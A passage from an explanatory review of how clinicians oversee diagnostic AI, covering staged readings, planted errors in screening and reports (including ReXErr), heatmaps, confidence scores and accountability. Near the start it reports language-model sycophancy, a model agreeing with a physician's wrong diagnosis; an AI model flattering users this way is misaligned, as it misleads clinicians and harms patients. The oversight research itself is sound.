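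The sample was only 29 cases for each order, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Everett and colleagues link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may then receive what looks like an independent second opinion supporting it. The title of a later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), describes both sides of the effect.

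A hospital can largely prevent the physician's answer from influencing the model's by sending the model the case without that answer, saving its response, and only then comparing the two. Telling the model to think independently is evidently not enough. Image-reading software doesn't usually have this problem, since it analyses the scan without receiving the radiologist's opinion.

### Marks on request in breast screening

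Gommers tested whether it helps to let radiologists decide when to see the AI's marks. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms once without AI, once with all its output on the screen from the start, and once with its marks hidden until they clicked a button.

The button made no measurable difference compared with showing everything. The area under the curve, the accuracy measure used earlier, was 0.830 with the button, 0.829 with everything shown and 0.800 without AI. On the 48 mammograms where the AI's score pointed to the wrong answer, the area under the curve fell from 0.383 without AI to 0.230 with the button and 0.213 with everything shown. Guessing would give 0.5, so these cases misled the radiologists even without AI.

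However, the button hid only the marks. The AI's overall category, such as low suspicion, appeared as soon as the radiologist opened the mammogram. Mammograms in the low category have no marks, so the button hid nothing when the AI missed a cancer. Radiologists found these cancers in 27% of readings without AI, 20% with the button and 12% with everything shown. But the percentages imply only nine such cancers, and the difference between the two AI displays was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that delaying the marks does little, but it did not test whether delaying a low-suspicion rating would help. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks on request, and three of those seven also wanted to hide the category.

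Screening programmes have adopted different arrangements without comparing them. According to Gommers, radiologists in the Capital Region of Denmark are instructed to consider the AI's marks only after evaluating the mammogram themselves. In the German PRAIM study, the AI labelled mammograms it classified as normal with high confidence, but showed suspicious areas only if the radiologist had decided not to recall the woman. Radiologists therefore saw the AI's reassurance before deciding and its alarms only afterwards. That seems the wrong way round for catching the AI's errors, since experienced readers are good at dismissing false alarms but much worse at finding cancers the AI has missed.

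When a reader has already committed to a decision, another option is to have someone else review the cases where the AI's result differs. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional review by senior readers. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. A less sensitive setting would have required 896 reviews and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

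About 90% of the additional reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, and the readers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms. The paper presents this as evidence that they were willing and able to overrule the AI. That is plausible, but some of the quickly dismissed flags could have been cancers, which only follow-up would reveal.

### Time, and first readings that become a formality

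Withholding the AI's answer until the clinician has decided seems to add little time in experiments. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, and Gommers' readers averaged 35 seconds with either display. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the team excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%. Even small delays matter in screening. Gommers estimates that a Dutch screening radiologist reads almost 270 examinations per working day, so ten extra seconds on each would add about 45 minutes.

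A radiologist under that kind of pressure could treat the first reading as a formality. Knowing that the AI's answer is one click away, she may enter "normal" after a glance and look carefully only after she sees the AI's marks. The software can make this easier, as in Fogliato's experiment, where every answer was set to "no" by default and a radiologist could record an image as normal without looking at it.

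In the eye-tracking experiment by Gommers and colleagues described earlier, radiologists decided when to turn on the AI's marks. Before they did, their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% when they read without AI. This hints that a first look may be less thorough when AI help is available. But the radiologists could already see the AI's category and knew they could keep looking after the marks appeared, so the result does not show how they would search if they had to commit to an answer first.

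A hospital could check for token readings by comparing the share of cancers that radiologists report in their first readings with the share they find in test films when no AI output will follow. It could also require the reader to enter her answer on a form with nothing pre-filled and to mark the location of anything suspicious. Neither requirement would force her to look carefully at a film she calls normal.

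### Does staging preserve skill?

A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's answer practises on every case and learns immediately where the AI disagrees, which is useful feedback when the AI is right. Both should help maintain her unaided skill, but she gets little practice if the first reading becomes a formality.

No one has measured whether withholding the AI's answer until clinicians have decided preserves their skill. The experiments by Fogliato, Everett and Rainey lasted a few sessions at most and tested how the order affected decisions, not what participants could do months later without AI. A proper test would assign clinicians to see the AI's answer either at once or only after committing to their own, then compare how well the two groups diagnose without AI after perhaps a year.

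The closest evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of AI Consult, which checks parts of a patient visit, such as the history and the diagnosis, and grades each green, yellow or red. The study tracked how often the program's first grade was red and concluded that the program was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Clinicians' diagnoses were wrong in 46% of the cases that ended red and 21% of those that ended green, so the grades partly reflect the quality of care.

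This is encouraging, but it doesn't test unaided skill, because the clinicians still had the program. They may have learned which omissions trigger an alert. A clinician who records a fuller history to avoid a red grade is probably giving better care, but she might stop if the program were taken away. She might also be no better at noticing an error that the program overlooks.

Staging does make deskilling easier to study. Each first reading records what the clinician concluded before seeing the AI's answer, so a hospital could track her detection rate for years without switching the AI off. A fall in that rate could mean that she has lost skill, or that she has come to rely on the AI to find what she misses. Occasional tests without any AI could help to distinguish the two.

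### What a jury might think

A recorded first reading may also protect the radiologist in court. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues had 282 people act as jurors in an invented case. A 50-year-old with signs of a stroke had a brain scan. The AI correctly flagged it as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

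For half of the jurors, the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view. For the rest, she had read it once without the AI and again with it. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had first read the scan alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the lower figure was close to that for a radiologist who had not used AI at all. (One paragraph of the article reverses the result, but its counts match the preprint's.)

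The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer from the effect of reading it twice. Participants also answered an online questionnaire on their own, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. Still, the experiment suggests how the order of reading could change a radiologist's incentives.

If the AI's result is on the screen from the start, a radiologist who thinks a flag is a false alarm may go along with it anyway, because jurors are likely to blame her if she dismisses it and turns out to be wrong. Reading the scan before seeing the result seems to remove most of this extra legal risk, which should make it easier for her to overrule the AI. But it also reduces the penalty for ignoring a correct warning, a mistake that showing the result later may encourage.

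The protection may also depend more on whether the clinician recorded a first reading than on how carefully she did it. If so, a hospital's lawyers might favour withholding the AI's answer until she has decided, even where the first reading is a formality.

The incentives could be quite different for the errors that matter most to oversight. Suppose a radiologist reports a bleed, sees that the AI labelled the scan normal, and changes her answer. If the bleed was real, her first reading would be evidence that she had spotted it and then deferred to the AI. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether reading twice reduces a radiologist's liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

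## Does planting deliberate errors keep clinicians alert?

Error injection means planting known errors among an AI's outputs and recording whether the clinician catches them. The idea is older than diagnostic AI. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to help radar operators and factory inspectors.

A hospital might plant errors for three purposes: to measure what share of errors its clinicians catch, which its ordinary records don't show; to train clinicians to expect errors by letting them see the AI fail; or to make errors more common in daily work, so that clinicians keep looking for them. Evidence that planted errors serve one of these purposes doesn't show that they serve the others. A test can measure the catch rate accurately without improving it, and a resident who checks carefully in the week after a course may have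 stopped by the following year.

### Fictional bombs in real bags

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. Their system, threat image projection, inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes its introduction in the United States. A screener who spots a weapon presses a button, and the system shows whether the image was planted. If it wasn't, the security team treats the weapon as real.

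In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The target was to project fictional threats into the images of 2.9% of bags. After catching a fictional threat, the screener had to examine the bag again without it. European rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

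The airport also sent auditors through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who caught more of the projected threats also caught more of these. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of passing such a test by about 1.5, which would raise the average 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a 90% score does not mean a screener would find 90% of real bombs.

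Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 projections per person to tell screeners apart with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 projections. The number grew over the four years because average scores approached 90%, leaving less room for screeners to differ. The screeners may have improved, or they may have begun to recognise the images.

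It is much less clear whether projection makes screeners more alert. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration would test this at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, but there seems to be no published comparison of checkpoints with and without projection. The effect on false alarms at the European airport is also unknown, because its system counted only total rejected bags, including many that screeners rejected for harmless reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

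The scanner in the American plan resembles a diagnostic AI. It searched each suitcase for explosives and showed the operator only the suspicious ones. Projection could test whether she would wrongly dismiss a true alarm, but not whether she would catch a bomb the machine had missed, because she never saw the bags it cleared. Planted errors would have the same limitation in a hospital that lets an AI remove the films it classifies as normal from the queue.

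Fictional threats can also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reported visible flaws in 24% of projected images. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same team, tested 83 screeners on 600 of the images and put the share of flawed images at about one in six. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but removing it would have raised the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

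### Do extra targets keep people looking?

Some of the best evidence for planting comes from sonar. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) injected artificial signals into sonar displays and told operators how well they were doing. The operators detected targets much sooner, and the benefit generally grew with time on watch. They also watched the screen more and became more willing to report targets and better at recognising them. False alarms rose modestly, but the operators quickly corrected most of them.

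Planted errors may help radiologists less than sonar operators, because a mammogram doesn't vanish the way a brief sonar signal can. The large British screening trial also found little sign that readers' attention fades during a session, so planted errors would have less lost attention to restore.

Experiments with still images give mixed results. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners detected weapons better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

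The effect of such a burst wears off within a few dozen images, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). It describes a laboratory study in which researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among 1,000 ordinary ones. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day would have to read 20 extra.

Chen and Howe instead mixed planted targets in throughout the task. Their participants, mostly students, looked for fuzzy discs that roughly resembled tumours. The plants raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants got feedback only on the plants. Chen and Howe compared this with an Australian screening procedure in which two people read every image. With plants and a single first reader, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling targets from harmless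 discs. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial.

That conclusion seems too strong for the oversight of AI. No hospital would plant errors in 40% of its cases, and the experiment also changed the number of readers and the review procedure. But Urbach (1995), in *The Use of Artificial Signals and Peak Shift*, also reported a discouraging result. Adding artificial signals to an inspection task did not increase the number of natural signals people detected.

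The kind of planted error also matters. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. But when people were searching for any tool, frequently showing them one tool helped them find a rare one. If mammograms work the same way, planting false alarms will not help radiologists notice cancers the AI missed.

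The earlier formula for rare errors gives a rough estimate of what planting errors at a realistic rate might do. In the screening example, 1 in 1,575 of the films that the AI passes contains a cancer. Planting one missed cancer per 200 of these films would raise the share to about 1 in 177, close to the rate among all the women screened. A radiologist with a d' of 2 who adjusted perfectly to the new rate would then catch about 69% of the AI's missed cancers instead of 27%. Per 10,000 women screened, she would find 2.5 more cancers, but she would also recall about 610 healthy women from the unflagged films instead of about 40.

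Real readers adjust much less than the formula predicts, so the benefit and the drawback would both probably be smaller. In the Boston study, Evans and colleagues inserted known cases into routine screening but had no comparison period without them, so the study can't show whether the planted cases helped.

Planted errors have to work through habit or a radiologist's dislike of being caught in a mistake. They don't change the odds that a real patient has cancer, so a perfectly rational radiologist who cared only about her patients would not adjust how carefully she checks because of them.

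### What clinical studies have tested

No published trial seems to have planted AI errors in routine clinical work. The Boston study came closest, but it planted mammograms with known outcomes, not mistakes by an AI.

The reader experiments with wrong AI advice planted AI errors, but away from real patients and at rates of 30% or more. They imply that a hospital could use planted errors to measure the share of AI errors its clinicians catch, and that the result might be uncomfortably low. None of them tested whether readers caught more of the AI's errors after seeing planted ones, so they do not show that planting errors improves detection.

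The most relevant evidence on training is still the experiment with 24 people and a simulated process plant, in which those who had seen the automated aid fail checked it more carefully later. Hodder, a medical student writing on the American College of Radiology's website, suggests that hospitals collect their AI's real mistakes for teaching. For example, residents might have to explain why an AI was wrong to identify scarring from an operation as an infection. This would be cheap and involve no deception, but Hodder offers no data on whether residents taught this way catch more errors.

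### Designing a planted error

A hospital can plant a whole case under an invented name, such as an old mammogram with a cancer that the AI missed. It can also alter the AI's output on a real patient, for example by hiding a correct mark. Planting an old case puts no patient at direct risk and uses a mistake the AI actually made. Altering an output avoids the work of inventing a patient, but it withholds correct advice that the real patient needs.

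An endoscopist's clinic list can't include invented patients, so any error planted there has to appear during a real procedure. If the software hides a correct mark during a colonoscopy, the endoscopist could leave a polyp behind, and she may have withdrawn the camera by the time the software reveals the test. Adding a false mark is safer but tests only how she handles false alarms. Recorded video outside the clinic seems a better way to test whether endoscopists notice polyps the software misses.

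The Boston researchers found a way to keep planted cases out of the medical record. They gave each mammogram a suitable history and a fictitious name, identity number and date of birth, changing the day and month but not the year. They also blocked the case from producing an official report. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal final report were then told that the case was planted. None reported having recognised one earlier. Evans and colleagues found the process challenging to set up but suggest that hospitals could use it for routine audits.

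A hospital that planted errors in the AI's output for real patients would need stricter safeguards. The software should hold back the report until it has restored the AI's true output and the clinician has looked again, as airport screeners re-examine a bag after a fake threat image is removed. The department also has to exclude planted errors from its statistics, or it will overestimate how often the AI fails.

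The Boston radiologists were not told about the planted cancers they missed. That makes sense in a study of miss rates, but a training programme that did the same would lose most of its value. Airport systems show screeners their misses as well as their hits. However, *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, does not support feedback as a remedy for missing rare fakes. Giving feedback only on planted errors might at least avoid teaching people how rare the targets are, because every message would concern an error.

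The timing should be unpredictable. Cormier and Fobes expected projections at irregular intervals to work much better than regular ones. If a plant appears in every 200th film, a radiologist who has just seen one can relax for the next 199. She can't predict when the next one will come if the software gives every film the same small chance of containing one.

### Writing plausible errors with ReXErr

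A hospital can plant real mistakes that an image-reading AI made on old scans, but if its AI drafts reports, it may not have enough known errors to plant. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce them, in which GPT-4o inserts three mistakes into a correct chest X-ray report. The team drew up 12 types of error with the help of three radiologists, based partly on mistakes in AI-written reports.

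The types fall into three groups, and the method normally draws one error from each:

- Five types change a detail that the report already contains, namely the name or position of a medical device, or the severity, location or measurement of a finding. The software searches for keywords first, so it won't move a tube in a report that mentions no tube. It favours details that seldom appear in reports, so that errors in them don't become too rare.
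- Three types change the substance of the report by adding a false finding, adding a device or denying a finding that is present.
- Four types are faults of language: a repeated sentence, a contradiction, a typing error or a word that sounds like the right one.

A second model, Llama 3.1, then labels each sentence as correct, wrong or neutral. Neutral sentences refer to earlier scans, so nobody could check them from the report and image alone.

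In one example, the original report describes severe fluid in the lungs and a breathing tube that ends 4.3 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. The altered version changes these findings to no fluid and 4.3 mm. Either error could harm a patient. But the end of the altered report still gives the distance as 4.3 cm, so a careful reader could find the distance error without looking at the X-ray.

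Rao and colleagues designed ReXErr to produce data for software that corrects reports, and it would need changes before it could test clinicians. Nearly every altered report contains a language flaw, so readers would soon learn that a misspelt or repetitive report has probably been altered. A better test would contain one dangerous error, stated consistently throughout the report, that readers could detect only by checking the image.

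None of the 12 types simply deletes a finding, either. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 real reports, and omissions were the most common kind. The researchers also planted 127 errors in other reports, and they acknowledge that planted errors can't fully reproduce the variety of real ones. Gan and Gan point out that a test with planted errors measures detection of only the kinds of error someone chose to plant.

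### How many plants a hospital needs

Suppose the true catch rate is about 70% and a hospital wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of plants required is

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

If one in every 200 reads contains a planted error, a radiologist who does 50 reads a day sees one every four working days. The table shows how long it would take to reach different goals. The last row assumes that the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

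| Goal | Plants needed | Working days for one reader | Working days for ten readers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 70% catch rate to within 10 points | 81 | About 320 | About 32 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 323 | About 1,290 | About 130 |
| Detect a fall from 70% to 50% | 91 before and 91 after | About 730 | About 73 |

A department can therefore track its overall catch rate within a few months, but a single radiologist would need well over a year for even a rough estimate. These numbers cover only one kind of error, so a hospital that wants separate catch rates for missed cancers, false alarms and wrong measurements needs 81 planted errors of each kind. It also has to keep their difficulty similar each time, or an easier batch will look like an improvement.

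A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a radiologist who overruled the AI every time would catch every error. Screening programmes can estimate the false-alarm rate more easily than airports can. Very few of the films that the AI passes contain a cancer, so almost every recall from that group is a false alarm, and the programme can count those recalls without planting errors.

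It is much harder to find out whether planting errors helps clinicians catch the AI's real ones. A trial would need about 91 real errors in each group to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. If the AI misses 6 cancers per 10,000 women, each group would need roughly 150,000 women, followed for long enough to discover which cancers the AI had missed.

### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm a patient. With invented patients, the danger is mainly indirect. A planted scan on an emergency list could delay a real one, and a radiologist who suspects a test might not phone the ward about an urgent finding. A hospital can largely avoid both problems by limiting planted cases to work that can wait, such as batches of screening films. When the AI's output for a real patient is altered, that patient's safety depends on the software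 restoring the correct answer every time. That risk is hard to justify if an old case would work as well.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who only ever see fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it projected nothing. They recommend continuing to send real threat items through security. Similarly, a radiology department could regularly show radiologists real cancers that the AI missed and someone later found.

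Planting errors also involves deceiving colleagues. The Boston radiologists had agreed in writing to take part in a study, and airport screeners know the system monitors them. A hospital can likewise announce the programme without announcing each planted error. Patients should not be identifiable from the old scans it uses. Asking patients to let the hospital alter advice about their own care is much harder to defend, because they accept a risk and get little or nothing in return.

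Clinicians might reasonably object to how managers use the scores. A radiologist who sees 55 planted errors in a year and catches 70% of them could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 58% to 82%. Disciplining her for such an imprecise score would be unfair, and it would encourage radiologists to warn one another about planted errors. A hospital could avoid this by publishing only the department's average and giving clinicians their individual results privately.

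Planted errors could also undermine trust in a good AI. In the screening example, one planted error per 200 films would mean about 50 planted misses per 10,000 women, compared with 6 real ones. The programme could address this by revealing every planted error and reporting the AI's real record separately. But a radiologist who knows that most misses are planted may care less about finding them, which could reduce the alertness the programme is meant to produce. Disclosure still seems the better policy, since she has to decide how far to trust the AI on real patients.

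Readers may learn to recognise the planted errors, which would inflate the measured catch rate and defeat the purpose. Using the AI's real mistakes on real scans removes most of the visual clues, and nobody reported spotting the Boston cases. Repetition is harder to avoid. The European airport had about 1,000 threat images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them every year. A radiology department could use far fewer, because each radiologist would see only about 55 planted errors a year and ten colleagues could share the same set.

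At the pace of British screening readers, one planted case in every 200 films adds only about a minute of reading every four days. Preparing the cases takes longer, and if planting makes radiologists more suspicious, the extra recalls could be a far greater burden than either.

A hospital might get more from the same effort by checking the AI directly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may struggle to notice when an AI has started to malfunction. Hospitals and developers may be better able to notice because they can compare many cases at once. Gan and Gan propose regularly scoring the AI without a clinician on new cases from current work. Planted errors can't replace that check because they test whether clinicians catch known mistakes, not whether the AI has begun to make new ones.

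## Do explanations, confidence scores, training or accountability help?

Planting errors takes preparation and some deception. Several easier measures change only what clinicians see on the screen or learn beforehand. Dratsch, who ran the mammography experiment with the invented AI product, suggested some of them to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Many developers also try to have the AI explain its output.

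### Heatmaps and boxes

In principle, a heatmap lets a radiologist check an AI's rating quickly. If the brightest area lies over healthy tissue, she has a reason to reject a high rating. The heatmap should help less when the AI misses a cancer, because it may show nothing near the tumour.

The best result for heatmaps comes from Pesapane's experiment in Milan, which secretly altered the AI's ratings. According to AuntMinnieEurope, when radiologists saw the rating before deciding, adding heatmaps cut the share of wrong ratings they followed from 36.1% to 17.8%. When they saw it after a first decision, heatmaps cut the share of readings in which they abandoned a correct decision from 33.9% to 17.2%. The least experienced radiologists gained the most.

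The true benefit is probably smaller. The team's adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would lower 36.1% only to about 24%. The heatmap round also came last, after the radiologists had seen the same films twice. The AI produced the heatmaps, but the researchers changed the ratings by hand. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, some might not have matched the altered ratings, which would have given the radiologists a clue. A real AI error might not offer that clue, because the heatmap and the rating come from the same faulty analysis.

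Other experiments found little or no benefit. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms with suggestions from a made-up AI that was wrong 27% of the time. One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. All three groups made about the same number of errors. Overall, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

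The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. The experiment shows that radiologists can look at an explanation and still follow the wrong suggestion beside it. It doesn't show how a real AI's heatmaps would affect them, because a senior radiologist drew these by hand.

The largest test involved 457 US hospital clinicians, who judged from written cases and chest X-rays why patients were struggling to breathe. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the AI also showed which parts of the image it had used. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

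Heatmaps add little even when the AI helps overall. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's answer, and only to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. The radiologists found it unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the edge of the tumour, while they were looking at the tumour itself.

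Boxes drawn on an image are easier to read, but they can encourage quick agreement with the AI. A randomised experiment gave 220 US physicians, most of them residents, simulated AI advice on eight chest X-rays. Some saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while the rest saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with the comparison X-ray. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with the comparison X-ray.

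The researchers also measured how quickly physicians moved towards the AI's diagnosis, which they called simple trust. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians did not seem to notice, since they rated the advice about equally useful with either explanation. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so boxes could still be better than no explanation. The experiment suggests that boxes help mainly by getting physicians to accept advice faster, which is useful only when the advice is right.

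### When the explanation fits the wrong answer

An explanation helps clinicians catch errors only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Citations might meet this condition, because a clinician can check whether a source supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

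Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. Based on the reported percentages, most of them found that the citations supported about 85% of CORA's right answers, but also 46% of its wrong ones. An apparently supportive citation is therefore useful evidence that CORA is right, but far from proof. It should raise the odds by a factor of about 1.9 (0.85 / 0.46), from 7:1 to 13:1.

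When the physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they usually gave up their answer if a citation seemed to support CORA. They kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases (34.8%), compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when no citation seemed to support CORA.

Deferring to CORA was often reasonable. When a citation seemed supportive and only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. When physicians saw no support, they may have been too reluctant to switch. CORA alone was right in 50 of those cases and the physician alone in 25, but physicians switched to CORA's right answer in only 17 of those 50. By keeping their own answers, they avoided 23 errors but missed 33 corrections.

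This does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their answers, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it. Still, a genuine and relevant source may not settle the question. For example, a guideline that recommends a drug for a disease supports prescribing it only if the patient has that disease.

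Tools that show their evidence can also mislead inexperienced clinicians. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines the sentences in a child's records that match the criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong. The percentages imply that trainees made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion, so the zero means little by itself, but clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Both groups remained confident whether or not the software was right.

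In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident in their decisions but no more accurate than they were with the AI's answer alone. A hospital that judges explanations by how much clinicians like them could therefore choose the wrong ones.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score could direct a clinician's effort to the outputs most likely to be wrong. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the outputs with a score of 70% are right. Gitau notes that image-reading networks tend to be overconfident and many products discard the score and show only a yes or no.

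We can use the earlier formula for rare errors to estimate how much a good confidence score could help. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and it marks 200 outputs as low confidence, including 70 of the errors. Then 35% of the low-confidence outputs are wrong, but fewer than 4% of the others. A reader with a d' of 2 who adjusts perfectly to these error rates would catch 76% of the errors marked low confidence and 27% of the rest, or 61 in total, compared with 46 without the scores.

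Despite this improvement, she now catches only 8 of the 30 high-confidence errors, instead of about 14. If the hospital uses the AI on patients unlike those in its training data, the low-confidence marks might fall on outputs at random. A reader who still trusted them would catch only 36 of the 100 errors, fewer than with no scores.

Real clinicians respond to these scores. In the breast imaging study where a heatmap alone did not help, adding the AI's certainty to the heatmap raised accuracy by 2.8%. The certainty score was also the main influence on whether radiologists changed their diagnosis. An uncalibrated score would presumably influence them just as much.

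Scores also leave many errors uncaught. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw images of blood cells with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty, so the score would have reassured the experts. They did not judge the same images without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced agreement.

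Showing uncertainty can even make clinicians less wary. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, they trusted the outlines more (3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2) and reviewed them faster (39 seconds instead of 45). These changes are an improvement if the physicians skipped only the correct parts, but trust and speed don't measure how many mistakes they caught.

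### The Lahore nudge trial

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, was designed to test confidence signals attached to a language model's advice. Its contacts, Qazi and Ali, ran the earlier trial with planted errors. Under the registered plan, 50 physicians with at least 10 hours of training in language models each diagnose six written cases in one session of about 75 minutes. They receive recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contain a deliberate error in three of the cases.

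Half of the physicians see the recommendations as plain text. The others also see two cues when they open a recommendation. One is ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other is a colour based on how confident three language models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) are in that recommendation, on average:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
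- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even then.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If two models are 95% confident and the third is 50% confident, their average confidence is 80% and the physician sees a red signal. If all three are 90% confident, she sees an orange signal.

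Both groups face the same errors, so a difference between them would show what the cues add. But physicians see both the accuracy figure and the colour or neither, so the trial can't separate their effects. Its main outcome also averages all six cases. If the cues made physicians distrust everything, they could help on the three wrong recommendations and do harm on the three right ones, and the average could show no effect. The plan to analyse the colours separately should help reveal such opposing effects.

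The trial probably tests the colours under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the three models may well recognise them. If ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 could easily repeat it when rating the answer, and the other two might share it. The physician would then see a reassuring colour on a wrong diagnosis. To measure the resulting harm, researchers would have to deliberately show some physicians green signals on wrong recommendations.

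Knowing an AI's accuracy may not have much effect by itself. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answer they were right only 49.8% of the time, much less often than if they had always agreed with it.

### Accountability and the patient's record

Making clinicians answer for their decisions may lead them to check more carefully, but it may also give a radiologist who fears blame a reason to agree with the AI, as the mock-jury experiment suggested.

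In one experiment, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists did the first reading without AI. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI products, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong: four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

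In one session, the researchers said that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would delete them. In the last session the results stayed in the file, and the supposed AI also drew a box around anything it called abnormal. The team excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story. The other five made these errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results:

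| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

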